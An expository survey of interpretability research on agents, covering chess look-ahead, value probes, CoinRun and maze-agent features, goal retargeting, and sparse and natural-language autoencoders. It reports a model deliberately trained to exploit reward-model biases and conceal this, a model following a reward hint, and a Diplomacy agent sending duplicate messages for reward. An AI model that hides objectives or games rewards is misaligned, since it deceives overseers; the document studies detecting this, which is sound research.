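Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess program that, like AlphaZero, normally combines a neural network with a separate search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, switched off the search to find out whether the network looks ahead by itself. Even without the search, the network plays at a rating of over 2600 on the website Lichess. (This version learned from examples that an earlier model's searches had produced, so it is not strictly a product of reinforcement learning.)

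The network is a 15-layer transformer with a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version did not, because they wanted positions in which simple rules of thumb fail. In each puzzle, Leela makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second.

They then made a small change to each position, such as moving one piece, that altered Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They patched activations from the changed position into the original, one square at a time. In the tenth layer, patching the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move, log(p/(1 − p)), by 1.88 on average, enough to lower its probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the most sensitive of the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the changed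 square and the square where the first move lands, reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average. Leela's choice of first move therefore depended unusually strongly on a square that matters only two moves later.

Part of the mechanism is an attention head, a component that moves information between squares. This head often moved information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Blocking that single connection, one of about 1.5 million attention values in the network, reduced the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles. Blocking all 4,095 of the head's other connections at once had a much smaller effect.

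A simple probe identified the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network. The probe was told where the first move landed, and it was tested only on puzzles that Leela solves and that have one clearly best line. The weaker trained version of Leela would be a stricter baseline, because it would show how accurately a probe can predict the third move from ordinary chess knowledge.

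The choice of puzzles also limits the conclusion. The opponent's reply landed on the same square as Leela's first move in 83% of them, compared with 47% of the puzzles the researchers started with. This was usually because Leela had sacrificed a piece. The results were weaker in puzzles without this pattern. Jenner and colleagues claim only that Leela looks ahead in some positions, and they did not test whether it compares different lines of play.

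Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, selected 609 puzzles in which Leela gave each of two good lines of play a probability of about one half. Disrupting the square of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other. This suggests that later consequences in both lines influence the choice. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, although the probe's accuracy for the seventh was low. Probes could also find the opponent's moves, but patching those squares had no clear direct effect.

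Different parts of the network were important in different kinds of position. The head that Jenner and colleagues had identified, for instance, was most important when checkmate was near. Cruz accepts that his results can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. But the same connections responded to a pattern of squares whether it occurred in moves one to three or moves three to five, which is harder to explain as memorised positions.

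An agent may have a real look-ahead mechanism that does not determine its move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' tests on "forgotten" puzzles to see whether look-ahead fails on them or works normally but is overridden. According to its subtitle, learned priors override look-ahead. A researcher who decoded a good plan from such a network could therefore predict the wrong move.

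### Subgoals in a team game

Raiman, Zhang and Wolski made an earlier attempt to read agents' intentions in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019). OpenAI Five played the team video game *Dota 2* and beat the world champions, OG, in April 2019. The researchers trained a model to predict subgoals from the agents' hidden states, and examined its predictions during the matches against OG. They found evidence that the agents planned towards subgoals minutes before carrying them out.

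A good commentator can often tell what a team will attack next because its heroes are gathering nearby or the opponents have left something undefended. Predicting an attack minutes ahead, even in a game that requires several actions a second, therefore doesn't show that the agents had already settled on a subgoal. To show that, the predictions would have to beat those of a model that received only the observable state of the game. A better test would be to edit the hidden state to represent a different subgoal and see whether the agents pursue it.

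### Looking for value estimates in a policy

Besides an agent's actions, a probe can predict how well things will turn out, which is what the critic estimates. In *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents*, Dumas, Laurito and colleagues looked for a similar estimate inside the policy, reasoning that a policy probably needs some idea of value to choose well. They describe the work as an initial exploration.

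They trained agents with PPO to play two-player *Pong* and tried to find value without using labels. One player's gain in *Pong* is the other's loss. If f(s) is the probe's output for a moment seen from one side and f(s′) is its output for the same moment seen from the other, a value estimate should therefore satisfy f(s) = −f(s′). The probe's training loss was

(f(s) + f(s′))² + α[(1 − |f(s)|)² + (1 − |f(s′)|)²]

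The first term penalises outputs that don't cancel out. The second, with weight α, pushes outputs towards 1 and −1, which prevents the probe from minimising the first term by always outputting 0.

This method found a value-like direction in the late layers of the critic. In some other layers, it found which side the ball was on and which side it was approaching. In the policy, the researchers could find value only with a supervised probe trained to predict the critic's output. They did not measure any probe's accuracy. The critic was also a poor source of labels, since it rated most positions as about even until the ball had passed a paddle.

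The loss function helps explain the failure. A probe that outputs 1 when the ball is on the player's own side and −1 when it is on the other has a loss of exactly zero. In an evenly balanced rally, the true values might be 0.1 and −0.1. These sum to zero, as they should, but they make the second term of the loss α × 2 × 0.9² = 1.62α. The ball's side therefore has a lower loss than the true value, so the method will find value only where no such simple feature is prominent.

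Robert Klassert, a member of the team, proposed four other loss terms for single-player games but reported no results. The first requires the estimate at each step to match the next reward plus the discounted estimate at the following step. The second requires it to match the total reward the agent goes on to receive. The third favors variation in the estimates, to keep the probe from giving every state the same value. The fourth requires the estimate for the trained policy to be higher than the estimates for noisier versions of it.

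Readers of Dumas and colleagues' work also discussed whether using the true reward is "cheating". It is a serious problem for a study of goals, because a probe trained on CoinRun's rewards would learn whatever best predicts getting the coin, even if the policy is heading for the wall. Klassert's last term avoids this problem because it doesn't use the reward. A competent policy should achieve its own goal better than a noisy copy does, whatever that goal is.

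A probe can also predict value from a simpler quantity. The whole-layer value probes for the Sokoban agent had an R² of at least 0.977, but they probably just relied on the number of steps the agent had left. Suppose one box remains. If it takes five more steps to place, the remaining reward is 10 + 1 − 0.5 = 10.5, ignoring discounting, and if it takes eight, the remaining reward is 10.2. The number of steps completely determines the value here, so an accurate value probe doesn't show that the agent rates one outcome above another.

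A genuine value estimate inside a policy would show which situations the policy treats as promising, but not why. If the estimate rises as the CoinRun agent nears the end of a training level, that is equally consistent with a goal of reaching the coin or the wall. The estimate also combines an outcome's desirability with the agent's chance of achieving it, so a low value may mean that the agent is indifferent to the coin or that a monster is in the way. To separate these explanations, a researcher would compare the estimates in levels where the coin and the wall are far apart and both are easy to reach. The researcher could then test whether the policy uses the estimate by raising it for one of them and seeing whether the agent goes there.

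## Finding concepts that nobody labelled

A probe can only find concepts that somebody has labelled, so a researcher may decode the positions of both the coin and the end wall while the agent pursues something else. Human concepts may also poorly describe what a network computes. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) looked for human ideas such as control of the centre in a chess network of grandmaster strength. Accuracy reached 85% in the early layers but only 50–65% in the deeper ones, which are closer to the choice of move. The deeper layers may hold the same ideas in another form, or ideas that chess players have no name for.

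Other methods find patterns in the activations before anyone interprets them. People then have to label each pattern and check the label, which can still be wrong.

### Objects in a CoinRun agent

One group of researchers trained a CoinRun agent with PPO for about 2 billion steps, then built an interactive display of what its network detects. The agent has no memory, and its network passes each image through five convolutional layers, which apply the same small pattern detectors at every position. The coin is the only reward, so the network's value estimate is roughly the probability of completing the level.

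At each position in the image, a layer has a list of numbers, one per channel. A single channel may respond to several kinds of object, so the researchers used non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) to look for patterns across channels. NMF takes a table A, with a row for every position in every recorded image and a column for every channel, and approximates it as a product:

A ≈ WH

Neither W nor H may contain negative numbers. Each row of H is a pattern across the channels, called a factor, and W gives the amount of each factor at each position. In an invented example with three channels, the two factors are (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3).

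| Image position | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Amount of factor 1 | Amount of factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Buzzsaw | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Coin beside buzzsaw | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Channel 2 responds to both objects, so it would be hard to interpret on its own, but each factor matches one object. The calculation uses only the channel values. A person added the first column after looking at the images.

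The CoinRun researchers did the same with real images, displaying the patches where each factor was strongest and naming it by hand. The factors in the third layer included coins, buzzsaws, enemies and the ends of platforms, although one name was tentative ("Left end of platform or bottom/right of screen?"). McGrath and colleagues also applied NMF to AlphaZero and found several factors that people could interpret.

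The display combines these factors with attribution, which estimates how much each activation contributes to an output. In a simple version, the contribution of activation aᵢ to the value estimate V is

aᵢ × ∂V/∂aᵢ

or the activation multiplied by the rate at which V rises with it. Adding up the contributions that belong to the buzzsaw factor shows how much the buzzsaws in view lower the agent's estimated chance of success.

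The agent failed about 1 level in 200, and the researchers could usually work out why. In one level, a moving enemy hid a buzzsaw. The agent couldn't remember the buzzsaw and drifted so far right in mid-air that it couldn't avoid it. In another, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump and stepped off a box onto an enemy. The researchers say they hand-picked these cases. They also searched for sudden errors in the value estimate. The estimate once jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin.

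That error suggests that something coin-like raises the value estimate, but not that the agent wants coins. The shape was next to a wall, and in training the coin was always at the end of the level, so the network may treat coin-like shapes as a sign that the end is near. Koch and colleagues tested a different CoinRun agent for goal misgeneralisation, and found that a coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimates when it was away from the end of the level. A factor called "coin" is ambiguous in the same way as a probe for "the coin is visible".

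### Making the agent blind to an object

To check the names, the researchers edited the network's weights to make the agent ignore a chosen factor, then recorded what killed it in 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels each agent failed, by cause.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
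| Edited to ignore buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Edited to ignore enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The buzzsaw edit caused many more deaths from buzzsaws and no more from anything else, which is strong evidence that the agent uses this factor to avoid buzzsaws. The other edit also increased deaths from enemies moving right, perhaps because enemies can change direction. To run this check, the researchers needed a label for the cause of each death, the kind of metadata that the factorisation did not require.

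The last row shows that the edited agent still avoided buzzsaws much better than an agent that couldn't see them at all. Repeated editing got the agent at most about halfway to full blindness without damaging its other skills, so the network must have ways to detect buzzsaws besides this factor.

### Does varied training make features easier to interpret?

The researchers found clear factors mainly in the third layer, where the network locates objects. CoinRun randomises the layout of objects in each level. They therefore proposed the "diversity hypothesis": a network tends to develop interpretable features for one kind of detail, such as objects or textures, when that kind varies enough during training, and not otherwise. If the levels vary too little, the network can memorise them without learning a general way to detect buzzsaws.

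They tested this by training two agents for each of several numbers of levels, from 100 to 100,000. Two researchers then judged how often eight features from each agent focused on sensible objects. On average, they judged the features interpretable 20% of the time with 100 training levels, 14% with 1,000, 68% with 10,000 and 84% with 100,000. The agents' success on unseen levels rose from 63% with 100 training levels to 99% with 100,000. With 100 levels, the value estimate climbed smoothly through each level, as if the agent had memorised how many steps remained, and its features focused on irrelevant background objects.

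The judgements were subjective. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one researcher's score was 52.5% and the other's was 8.75%. The raters could also sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on. The researchers call the hypothesis "highly unproven". If it is right, misgeneralised goals will be harder to find, because they tend to arise where training did not vary. CoinRun's layouts varied, but the coin was always at the end of the level, so little in training would make the network represent the coin and the end separately.

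### Colouring a maze agent's activations

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) tried a more hands-on approach with an agent from the same research on goal misgeneralisation. The agent controls a mouse in a maze, and the cheese was in the top-right region during training. The input image has four kinds of pixel (wall, floor, mouse and cheese), which form four clusters when plotted by their red, green and blue values. A later layer may have 64 channels instead of three colours, but its pixels might still form clusters.

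The first tool, PixCol, displays the output of a clustering algorithm as an image. When the user points at a pixel, every other pixel in its cluster lights up, and the user can colour and name the cluster. The second, NDSP, is a scatter plot that the user can rotate through many dimensions to find pixels in the wrong cluster. In one case, the bottom-left corners of the maze looked inconsistent in PixCol. NDSP showed that the algorithm had merged two neighbouring clusters, and separating them by hand completed the corners.

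The first layer was easy to interpret. Its clusters corresponded to the mouse, the cheese, straight paths and corners. Each type of corner had four clusters, perhaps because the layer's 3-by-3 detectors can overlap a corner in four ways. In the second layer Trim and Grayston examined, the mouse's cluster seemed to spread along the paths leading away from it. They speculate that the network was starting to fill in the routes open to the mouse, but acknowledge that they don't fully understand this layer.

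They also examined a layer about halfway through the network, where other researchers had found channels that track the cheese. Clustering worked poorly there, with one algorithm putting most pixels in a single cluster and many of the rest in clusters of their own. Trim later built colouring tools that don't require clusters, including a brush that spreads paint to all pixels with similar activations, but these still did not reveal the cheese signal. Trim thinks this is probably a shortcoming of the tools, calls the results too subjective to strongly support any specific conclusion, and asks whether the clearer images come from a better technique or from wishful thinking.

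The failure is understandable because the cheese affects few of the 256 pixels in the layer's image. Clustering groups pixels by overall similarity across 128 channels, so a signal in a few channels at a few pixels can easily be lost among the walls and paths. Even in the first layer, one algorithm scattered the mouse's pixels among other clusters. A probe trained on the cheese's position would be trained to detect the cheese's signal, however rare it was. An agent's goal may well occupy a small part of its activations, in which case methods that search for the most common patterns are likely to miss it.

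### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can provide separate features for much rarer patterns. It is a small network that converts a list of activations x into a much longer list of feature values z, and then tries to rebuild x from z:

z = max(0, W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

loss = Σ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term of the loss penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises every active feature, so the autoencoder learns to describe each situation with few features, and with fewer still when λ is larger.

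Suppose the activations are (3, 4) and three features are available, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild the activations exactly by using the first two features at strengths 3 and 4, or by using only the third at strength 5. The penalty is 7λ in the first case and 5λ in the second, so it prefers the third feature. If this combination of activations often occurs when, say, a buzzsaw is beside a wall, training will tend to provide a feature for it. (The directions must have a fixed length, or the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by making them longer and the strengths smaller.)

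Nobody can inspect hundreds of thousands of features by hand, so researchers usually have a language model read the passages that activate each feature most strongly and write a description of the feature.

### A language model learns Diplomacy

In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) used SAE features to study the language model Qwen3-235B while it was being trained with reinforcement learning to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and betray each other. The model's main reward was 1 point for each supply centre gained, with a small bonus for sending messages. The researchers had 6,400 game transcripts from two training runs, only one of which improved the model's play. Most of their analysis used 900 transcripts from that successful run.

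The SAE came from a different language model than the agent, Gemma, which processed the agent's transcripts. The SAE's 262,000 features served as automatic tags for the text. Researchers can therefore use the method without access to the agent's weights, but it can't find anything the agent represented but never wrote down. The transcripts did include the agent's reasoning between moves.

Yan and colleagues looked for features that became more or less common in the agent's own text during training. A language model described the features, rated how interesting they were and grouped similar ones. The agent increasingly adopted a Napoleonic persona with royal titles, a concept that people would be unlikely to think of labelling.

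The features also revealed an unexpected side effect of the reward. The agent earned 0.02 points for each message it sent during movement phases, and it learned to send duplicates. It also began to write duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. This looks more like a general habit of repetition than the pursuit of reward. A researcher who labelled only rewarded actions would have missed the duplicate diary entries.

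In the failed run, the agent never learned to use the tool that ends a phase of the game. A feature for correct use of this tool differed between the two runs from the sixth training step onward, three steps before their rewards diverged. But the researchers knew which run had failed when they looked for differences, and they had only one failed run and one successful run. The method is therefore still untested as an early warning of failure.

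### Checking the descriptions

Yan and colleagues checked their findings unusually thoroughly. Three experts rated the helpfulness of grouped features at 0.85 out of 1 and that of individual features at 0.63. The researchers then gave language models two passages, one from early in training and one from late, and asked which was earlier, with and without a description of how a feature changed during training. The description significantly improved accuracy for 90% of grouped features and 45% of individual ones.

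This test was easier than it sounds, because the researchers chose one passage for having the feature active and the other at random. If the description was "royal titles become more common", a judge could succeed by picking the passage with royal titles as the later one, whether or not the trend was real. The test therefore measured whether the description fit the feature. When the researchers drew both passages at random, descriptions of SAE features still improved accuracy by 7 percentage points on average.

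The descriptions helped people less consistently. In a study with 32 participants, a description of how the agent divided the map into spheres of influence raised accuracy by 52 points, but one about switching to foreign languages lowered it by 28, partly because some of the passages contained no foreign words. Even an interesting description can therefore make people's predictions less accurate.

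The researchers also added ten of the described behaviours to an untrained model's instructions, and its average score rose from 38.20 to 43.65. They report ten games in each condition and a t statistic of 2.91. If the reported spreads are standard deviations, though, ten games per condition would give a t statistic of about 2.06, which is borderline significant, while 2.91 fits 20 games per condition. Even a solid improvement would show only that the ten behaviours help as a group, not which of them matters.

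### New chess concepts from AlphaZero

A common pattern in an agent's activations need not affect its decisions. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, the published version of *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, instead started from AlphaZero's choices. AlphaZero's search compares many possible lines of play from a position. The researchers took the line it preferred and a worse one, and recorded the network's activations after each move t, written zₜ⁺ for the preferred line and zₜ⁻ for the other. They then looked for the vector v with the smallest Σ|vᵢ| that satisfies

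v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ for every t

AlphaZero's preference replaces the human label, so the vector v represents something that is more present throughout the line AlphaZero prefers. If AlphaZero prefers that line because it avoids something, the inequality is reversed. As written, a vector of zeros would satisfy the condition, so a usable version has to require some margin.

Many vectors found this way describe familiar ideas or fit only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. They used each vector to find positions that illustrate the concept, then looked for an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of those positions. They trained this "student" on some of the positions and tested it on others. They kept only the concepts the student could learn, which eliminated 97.6% of them. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because activations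 from human games described them as well as activations from AlphaZero's games did.

Students trained on a concept's positions learned faster than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. But the first group also improved more on the random positions, so the concept's positions may have been more instructive in general.

Finally, four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve puzzles based on the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

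| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters solved 25% of the puzzles before studying AlphaZero's solutions and 47% after. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two. These results are encouraging given how strong the players already were, but the study had no comparison group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may have learned only that the answer was likely to be a strange move.

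The researchers gave the grandmasters no names for the concepts, and one concept proved difficult to name. In one puzzle for this concept, AlphaZero provokes a pawn move that weakens the black king, then gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop to gain a long-term advantage. In another, it prepares an unconventional pawn sacrifice. The researchers describe the concept as improving the placement of pieces while exploiting the opponent's weaknesses, but warn that this description may be incomplete. To explain the concept further, they linked its vector to concepts that people had already labelled, such as control of space. A concept can therefore be useful to a network, and partly teachable, even when people can describe it only roughly.

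### Putting activations into words

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, skip the list of features and produce a written description directly. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives a list of activations h and writes a short text. The reconstructor receives only that text and tries to recover h. Their joint loss is the average squared distance between h and the reconstruction ĥ, and the researchers report

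FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. This "fraction of variance explained" is the equivalent of R² for a probe. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for texts that lead to smaller errors.

The loss doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. In early experiments, some runs produced garbled text while reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries written by another language model, Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked it to imagine what a model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. This training raised the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4, and reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The summaries therefore act as a kind of label from the start, and the researchers accept that they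 introduce unknown biases.

The method can suggest explanations that nobody would have thought to test. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, as if the model had inferred that the user was a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to search the training data, where they found questions translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language.

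The researchers could also edit a description, reconstruct activations from both versions and steer the model with the difference. In one test, a user asked for an odd number, but the instructions contained a hint that even numbers earned reward. The model usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced a vector that made odd answers more common than random vectors did. This is evidence that the description captured something the model was using. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and they could not reproduce it through the model's public interface.

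### Auditing a deliberately misaligned model

The most relevant test for a study of goals used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective. Its developers first trained it on documents about an invented academic paper that listed 52 biases of reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide this. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because it believed reward models favoured this.

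Automated investigators, themselves language models, had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting such biases. Investigators with an NLA could do this without access to the training data, and the NLA also raised the success rate of those with access to all of it. An SAE did not reliably help in either case. It had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the objective that connected them. When investigators could search only the data from the first stage of training, which contained the invented paper, a simple text search worked well and the NLA added nothing.

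The scoring still relied on people's judgements. Another language model graded the investigators' reports, using rules that the researchers had adjusted to match their own verdicts on 22 reports. They had added a rule that gave credit for evidence from inside the model, because an earlier set of rules gave such evidence too little credit. The addition was reasonable, but it favours tools that produce this kind of evidence.

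It is also unclear how much of the successful descriptions came from the activations. The verbaliser started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained information about the invented paper. It might therefore mention reward-model biases even when the activations it receives do not encode them. The same objection applies to powerful probes, and here the probe is a whole language model. Giving the same verbaliser activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would help to measure how often this happens.

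Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbaliser could infer more than the activations contain. It also makes many false claims about the text the model has just read, and this did not improve with training. General themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring words were more often true. The researchers therefore recommend looking for repeated themes and confirming them by other methods. The results also depend on the layer, as an NLA trained on a later layer of the misaligned model described specific biases but never mentioned reward models.

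Another limit is the amount of computation the method needs. Training an NLA for a model with 27 billion parameters took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, and describing each list of activations takes about 500 tokens (words or parts of words). The method also works only if the agent is a language model, because a copy of the CoinRun agent could not write a description.

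## Attempts to find and change an agent's goal

If a network stored its goal separately from its skills, a researcher could swap in a different goal and the agent would pursue it just as competently. John Wentworth has called this kind of swap "retargeting the search". *Looking for goal representations in an RL agent*, a blog post about one attempt, points out that besides finding the part of the network that sets the goal, the researcher must decide what the agent should pursue and know how to express that in the agent's own concepts. Most attempts so far have dealt with finding the goal, in small agents whose surroundings contain few things to pursue.

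### A maze agent with two destinations

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied an agent that Koch and colleagues had trained with PPO for their research on goal misgeneralisation. The agent controls a mouse that starts in the bottom-left corner of a maze and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5-by-5 block of squares in the top-right corner. The network has 15 convolutional layers, 3.5 million weights and no memory.

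When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it, sometimes heads for the top-right corner, and in a few mazes reaches neither. Each maze has only one direct route between any two squares, so the routes to the cheese and the corner separate at a single point, which the researchers call the decision square. They ran the agent once in each of 10,000 mazes, then discarded those with no decision square and those with the cheese in its old region. In the remaining 5,239, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time.

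Mini and colleagues then tried to predict the agent's choice from facts about the maze, using logistic regression. Three distances were reliably useful:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The agent was less likely to go for the cheese when any of these three factors was larger. Together they predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always predicting "cheese". The distance from the cheese to the corner mattered most. Without it, accuracy fell to 75.9%, while dropping either of the other two lowered it by less than a percentage point.

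The effect of the third distance is surprising, because an agent that maximised its discounted reward would respond to how many steps away the cheese was, not how close it looked. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing nearby cheese triggers the agent's pursuit of it. The evidence for this is not strong, because the two distances from the decision square tend to rise together, which makes their effects hard to separate. When the researchers repeated the analysis on 13 agents trained with cheese regions of different sizes, the third distance had no effect in three of them and the opposite effect in a fourth. The other two distances had the expected effect in all 13.

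The group had described the agent earlier in a blog post, also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023). A commenter on the post contrasts this agent with one trained with the cheese always in the single top-right square. That agent could earn the full reward by going to the square, so it learned to go there rather than to seek cheese. But when the cheese could be on any open square of a 5-by-5 region, an agent that only went to the corner would often have missed it, so the agent had to learn something about cheese as well as the corner. The commenter takes this as evidence for shard theory, which holds that training produces several goals (shards), each active in different circumstances.

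The behaviour alone does not settle that, because a single rule that weighed the cheese's distance against the agent's tendency to head for the corner would produce the same choices, as would a set of reflexes with the same triggers.

### Channels that track the cheese

The researchers next looked inside the network. About halfway through, it has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly matches the layout of the maze. By moving the cheese and watching the channels, they found 11 whose positive values moved with it. (These are the channels that Trim and Grayston's colouring tools later failed to reveal.)

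If the 11 channels affect behaviour only by carrying the cheese's location, replacing their activations with those from a completely different maze should not change what the agent does, as long as the cheese is in the same place in both. Activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should make the agent act as if the cheese in its own maze had moved. Mini and colleagues call this form of patching resampling.

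In a test on 200 mazes, replacing the channels' activations with those from mazes where the cheese was elsewhere changed the agent's most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore matter mainly because they carry the cheese's location, though the 11% suggests that they carry something else too.

In a second version of the test, the researchers replaced either the 11 cheese channels or, as a control, 11 others chosen at random. They measured the average change in the action probabilities across every open square of 30 mazes.

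| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's location made a difference only for the cheese channels, as the hypothesis predicts. But about 70% of the cheese channels' effect remained when the location was unchanged, and Mini and colleagues say the result is somewhat weaker than they would expect if the hypothesis were entirely accurate. The measure also averages over all the squares in a maze, most of which offer no real choice, so it dilutes a large change at the one square where the agent has to choose.

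### Redirecting the mouse with one activation

To redirect the agent, Mini and colleagues changed one activation out of 32,768, without any retraining. They set the activation, in channel 55, to +5.5 at the grid point that corresponded to where they wanted the mouse to go, then let the network calculate its action as usual. The mouse often went there and ignored the real cheese.

The paper gives no overall success rate. It measures how strongly the policy favours the direct route to a square, by taking the geometric mean of the action probabilities along that route:

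P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

Here t is the number of steps and pᵢ is the probability of the correct action at step i. If a route has two steps with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, P is the square root of 0.36, or 0.6. In 13-by-13 mazes with the cheese removed, P averaged 0.647 over every open square after the edit to channel 55. It averaged 0.695 when the researchers edited all 11 channels, using a smaller value in each.

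These figures are probabilities for single steps, not for reaching the target. With a probability of 0.695 at every step, the mouse would complete a ten-step route without deviating only 2.6% of the time. It would arrive more often than that, because it can pause or turn back after a wrong step. In the comments under the post, one of the researchers guessed that editing about 11 activations would succeed about 50% of the time for targets in the top left of the largest mazes and 14% for those in the bottom right, but added that nobody had calculated the actual rates.

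Retargeting worked worst for places far from the route between the starting point and the top-right corner. Similarly, when the researchers patched in activations from a maze with cheese in the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top-right corner instead. This resembles how the unedited agent ignores real cheese far from the corner. But real cheese placed on a square attracted the mouse more strongly than any of the edits, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers did not find.

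### Is the location of the cheese a goal?

A reader of the post asked why the researchers described channel 55 as part of the agent's motivation to seek cheese, when it might just encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is. One of the researchers replied that a motivation has to be made of parts that are not themselves motivations. On this view, channel 55 belongs to a circuit that draws the agent to a place, and changing where the agent "thinks" the cheese is counts as changing the motivation. Another researcher replied that the 11 channels seem to start slightly different computations, each encouraging cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions.

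The reader's objection matters in practice because moving the apparent cheese can send the mouse to another square but can't make it want something other than cheese. The reader also argued that this kind of control would not scale, because nobody could reliably predict how a cleverer agent with complicated plans would respond to a false belief.

In a second set of edits, Mini and colleagues recorded the agent's activations at the starting square with and without the cheese, and called the difference the "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector at every step made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese at decision squares. Random vectors of similar size made its behaviour incoherent instead, so the effect was specific to the cheese vector.

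Subtracting the cheese vector seems to stop the agent from seeing the cheese rather than from wanting it. In many mazes, the subtraction had the same effect as deleting the cheese from the picture. The same vector also worked in other mazes, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its location in the original maze. Adding the vector had no effect on cheese-seeking, which makes sense if the agent could already see the cheese clearly. Another reader pointed out that the same subtraction would work trivially on the image, and suggested that the layer where it stops working might be where the agent begins to plan its moves.

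The researchers also built a "top-right vector" by comparing each maze with a version in which the mouse could get further into the corner. Adding it made the agent more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to. When they subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector together, they got both effects. This suggests that the two destinations influence the policy at least partly independently, as the hypothesis of several goals would predict. However, the top-right vector may also work by changing what the agent perceives, since the researchers made it by changing the maze.

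### Three keys and a gem

The maze agent had only one kind of object to seek. Another researcher extended the work to Heist, a game from the same collection in which the agent may have to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open the locks blocking its way to a gem. The researcher used PPO to train a network with five convolutional layers, smaller than the maze agent's, for about 800 million steps. Even with all the locks removed and a clear path to the gem, the agent went for the blue key first about 93% of the time. Koch and colleagues' key-collecting agent similarly gathered keys it did not need.

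To find out how the network distinguishes the objects, the researcher recorded "parallel rollouts". The agent walked once through a T-shaped maze. At every step, the researcher made four versions of the picture, identical except for the object at the end of one arm, and recorded the network's activations for each. Any difference between the recordings must therefore come from the object.

The same channels in the network responded to all four objects, including the blue key and the gem, but with different average strengths. During the walk, a channel's average activation rose and fell in almost the same way for every object, with mean correlations of 0.956 in one layer and 0.931 in a later one. These correlations are limited evidence, because all four recordings shared the same walls and agent movements, and a channel that mostly tracked the agent's position would show the same pattern. The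 steady gaps between the four objects' activation curves are better evidence that activation strength distinguishes the objects.

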